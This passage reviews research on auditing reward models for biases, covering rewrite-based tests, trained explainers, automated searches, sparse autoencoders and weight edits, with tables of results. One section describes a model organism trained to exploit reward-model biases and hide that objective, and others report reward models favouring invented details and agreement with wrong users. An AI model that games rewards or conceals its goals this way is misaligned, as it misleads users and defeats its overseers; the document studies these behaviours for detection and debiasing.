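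They tested the method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. To create a misleading pattern, they added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that did. One review scored as follows:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Spelling mistakes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

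Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. Across the whole set of reviews, the double rewrite's estimates stayed near zero as the researchers added more mistakes, while those from the single rewrite and the simple comparison of reviews moved further from zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of everything else. The first assumption would fail if, for example, the rewriter added new facts when making a response more complex but left them in when simplifying it. The instruction matters too, because "make this more helpful" can mean several things. People have to read the rewrites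 to check that the right feature changed.

Length, complexity and helpfulness had much smaller effects on the scores of leading reward models when measured by the double rewrite than by a simple comparison. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. They also examined a reward model built to correct several biases in an earlier one, including a preference for length. By their measure, the newer model's preference for length had fallen less than it seemed to, and the model may have begun to penalize complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so cost is not a serious obstacle.

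### Explanations that have to pass two tests

The double rewrite measures a feature that the auditor already suspects. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model, the explainer, to suggest features:

1. The explainer reads two responses to the same prompt, knowing which one the reward model scored higher.
2. It writes short descriptions of what may have earned the higher score, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity."
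3. For each description, another language model adds the behaviour to the worse response and removes it from the better one, changing as little else as possible.
4. A description passes if the addition raises the reward and the removal lowers it.
5. Direct preference optimization trains the explainer to favour descriptions that passed both tests over those that did not.

Once trained, the explainer can describe a new pair without any rewriting. The table shows how often descriptions passed both tests when the explainer was Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Before the last step, Qwen3-4B had only learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4o, a larger model.

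| Reward model | Before training on test results (%) | After (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 32.33 | 48.44 | 35.57 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 27.14 | 41.43 | 35.00 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 37.96 | 42.86 | 38.11 |

If every rewrite moved the reward up or down at random, about 25% of descriptions would pass both tests. Some of the scores before training are therefore close to chance. Even after training, more than half of the descriptions fail at least one test, though some of these failures may come from poor rewrites of a correct description.

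Testing in both directions protects against a rewriter that improves every response, because removing the attribute would then raise the reward too. It does not protect against an addition that changes more than intended. In one example, the question is "Why can cattle fly?", and the worse response contradicts itself about whether they can. To make it more direct, the rewriter inserted "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, which also made it more accurate, and the reward rose by 2.73. When the rewriter made the better response less direct but left its facts correct, the reward fell by only 1.31.

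The descriptions can still reveal a real fault. RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 to a step-by-step solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 that ends with v = 24, and 2.4 to a response that only states v = 4. Both answers are wrong, since v is −1. Removing the steps from the first response lowered its reward by 3.6, so most of its lead came from steps that looked careful.

### Searching for conflicts with a judge

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a program that searches for features that a reward model favours but a stronger language model, used as a judge, does not. One language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring responses. Others rewrite responses to add or remove each feature. The program keeps the features for which the reward and the judge's preference conflict most, generates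 variations on them, and repeats. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time.

The search covered 20 topics and was run on Skywork-V2-8B, which led a ranking of reward models at the time. It produced 17 candidates from seven of the topics, and ten of those candidates passed a strict statistical test on new prompts.

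The strangest discovery was that the reward model often favoured text with three spaces between words. One of the sampled responses happened to contain a typing error, and the search went on from there:

| Round | Feature | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 2 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 3 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
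| 4 | Triple spaces | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features were the opposite of what the search was meant to find. The program reached the third only by varying those two, so a single round of guesses would probably have missed it.

A more serious bias appeared in answers to questions about events that never happened. When Wang and colleagues added specific invented details to these answers, the reward rose by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of that size gives an answer a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred the answers with invented details only 16% of the time.

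Preferences can also depend on the topic. The reward model strongly favoured lists when the prompt asked for a how-to guide, but not across a broad mix of prompts. An auditor who tests only a broad mix could miss a preference that is strong in one kind of conversation.

To find out what the search misses, the researchers planted known preferences in a reward model, such as one for opening with "Sure" or "Certainly". The first round of proposals often included the planted feature, even when other influences on the reward were much stronger. This happened most reliably when some of the sampled responses had the feature and others did not. The search is therefore likely to miss a feature that the sampled language models hardly ever produce, even though a model in training might start producing it by chance.

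### Looking inside the reward model

An auditor with access to the network's internal activity can look for preferences without first imagining them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally matches one recognizable concept. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) trained six sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on different layers of a reward model with 7 billion parameters. They did not find all the features that affected the reward, and were unsure whether the method was better than reading high-scoring responses and guessing.

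Wang and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders in early experiments, but these worked less well than their search. Newer work of this kind, cited by He and colleagues, includes Shi and colleagues (2025), on safety, and Zhang and colleagues (2026), who use a sparse autoencoder to make the reward model interpretable.

A simpler internal method starts from a suspected preference. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collect pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as length. They record the activity h in the last layer for each response, average it separately for responses with and without the feature, and take the difference as the feature's direction p, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction:

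h′ = h − α(p·h)p

where α sets the strength of the removal. The final reward is usually a weighted sum of this activity, w·h, so the removal changes it by −α(p·h)(p·w). This is zero if the weights w do not respond to the direction at all. Replacing the weights with w − α(p·w)p would have exactly the same effect, so an auditor can remove a preference by editing only the last set of weights. *BiasReducer* (2026) also changes only these weights, in five reward models.

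Fein and colleagues examined five reward models, four recent ones and an older one called DeBERTa. To test for a length preference, they compared the scores for three answers to a school mathematics problem: a wrong one, a concise correct one of about 170 words, and a wordy correct one of about 480. DeBERTa favoured wordiness. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, favoured concision and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in both cases.

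All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing the corresponding direction reduced this penalty. Afterwards, the models still preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly, but preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong.

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. The researchers kept only questions for which a reward model scored the right answer highest. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful information inside these models, so no single direction represents only the unwanted agreement.

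### A blind test with a hidden answer

An auditor who finds five biases in an ordinary reward model cannot know how many others were missed. The spelling mistakes in the film reviews and the planted openings address this problem on a small scale, but the researchers who planted them also ran the tests. In a blind test, the auditors do not know what they are looking for.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with four human teams. The test examined a language model that exploited reward models' biases, not a reward model itself. Its developers first trained it on artificial documents stating that reward models have certain biases, then trained it to exploit some of these biases and conceal its objective. That objective was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even if the score was undeserved.

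Three teams with the model's weights and training data all found the objective. A fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. This suggests that wide access helps a great deal, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The training data also contained documents describing the biases, which auditors of an ordinary reward model would not have.

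Sheshadri and colleagues have since released a replication of the model and its datasets, so that others can test auditing methods on it. In a similar blind test for reward models, researchers could plant several preferences, some harmful and some useful, and ask auditors to find them and tell which are harmful.

### When a preference counts as a bias

Each of these methods can show that a reward model prefers responses with a certain feature. To call that preference a bias, an auditor also has to decide that the feature has nothing to do with quality, and researchers make this decision in different ways.

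The tests on school mathematics have the firmest basis, because a correct answer should not score below a wrong one just because it is wordy. But this standard works only for tasks whose answers can be checked, which Fein and colleagues list as a limitation.

Wang and colleagues use a language model as a judge, then do a manual check. One of their 17 candidates is advising someone distressed about a conspiracy theory to speak to a mental health professional, which many people would consider good advice. The judge may be right that the advice doesn't belong in these answers, but another judge could reasonably disagree.

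He et al. use a language model to pick out behaviours that seem unrelated to the substance of an answer. One of the six they identified in RM-Mistral-7B is adding precise statements of uncertainty. In their illustration, the added "80–90% confidence" has no basis in the question, so it only makes the answer look careful. A range based on evidence would improve the same answer, but a reward model that cannot check the evidence will probably reward both kinds of range.

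Even a response's length can be informative. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained reward models on a public set of human comparisons and gave them four extra measurements: the response's length, its toxicity, signs that it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. A standard measure of how well the models predicted people's choices, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each measurement had only a weak effect on its own. People may choose a longer answer because it contains more or because it looks more thorough, and the comparisons alone are not enough to tell which.

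An auditor can test for a suspected bias by showing people pairs of rewritten responses that differ only in the suspected feature. If people who have time to check the facts are indifferent to the feature, but it changes the reward model's scores, that is much stronger evidence of a bias than a language model's opinion.

### What debiasing costs

Removing a direction from the network's activity had little effect on general accuracy. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues measured an average of 70.1% before removing the directions for length, position and doubt together, and 69.3% after. They confirmed with a statistical test that the loss was smaller than 5 percentage points. But 5 points is roughly the gap between first and fifth place in the benchmark's ranking, so this test would not rule out a loss that matters to a developer choosing between leading models.

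The strength of the removal needs to be chosen carefully, because a setting that repairs one reward model can damage another. The researchers measured the correlation between each reward model's preference for high, medium or low stated confidence and the correctness of the answer. For one Skywork model, full removal of the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times as much reduced it to 0.01. For another, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13.

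*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also presents a method that does not change how the reward model is trained. It targets five stylistic biases, including those related to response length and number of paragraphs.

He et al. retrain the reward model instead. They take human comparisons and add a suspected behaviour to the rejected response, leaving the preferred one unchanged. The reward model then has to learn that the behaviour does not make a worse response better. They also retrain each model on the same amount of ordinary comparisons, to separate the effect of the edits from that of extra training. RewardHackBench tests resistance to superficial tricks, and JudgeBench tests general judgement.

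| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original | Ordinary data | Edited data | JudgeBench: original | Ordinary data | Edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 | 58.57 | 59.43 | 60.29 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 | 63.51 | 61.60 | 62.18 |
| Skywork | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 | 70.69 | 71.47 | 70.29 |

Editing the data gave the best resistance to tricks in all three cases, and general judgement changed by less than 2 points. But ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement, so the discovered biases account for the smaller part. Skywork's result on flattery and agreement fell from 79.52 to 77.14, a loss that the overall score doesn't show.

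### Whether the preference matters in training

Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may never learn some of these biases, because the text they favour may be very far from anything it would write. The formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength β gives a rough idea of which biases to worry about. Suppose β is 0.1 and a language model starts out writing triple spaces in one response in a million. A bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds by e^4.1, or about 60, so triple spaces remain very rare. With the same starting rate, a bonus of 2.52 for invented details would multiply the odds by about 90 billion, and nearly every answer to a question about a made-up event would contain them. Real training usually stops well short of the best policy, so these figures help rank biases but do not predict behaviour.

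Training a language model with the reward model and observing whether it learns the preference would provide direct evidence. Fein and colleagues did not examine this, and the closest they came was generating 64 answers to each mathematics question and selecting the one with the highest reward. Removing the length direction raised the accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Training can make rare answers common, which selecting among answers a model already writes cannot do. Reber and colleagues also leave open how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects a language model trained with it, and He and colleagues judged their repaired reward models by benchmark scores.

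These studies therefore give an auditor good reasons to suspect a preference, but little evidence about how removing it would affect training. For example, RM-Mistral's preference for ordered steps raised a wrong solution's score too much, but it might also encourage a language model to work through problems it would otherwise get wrong. An ablation comparing training with the original and edited reward models would settle this.
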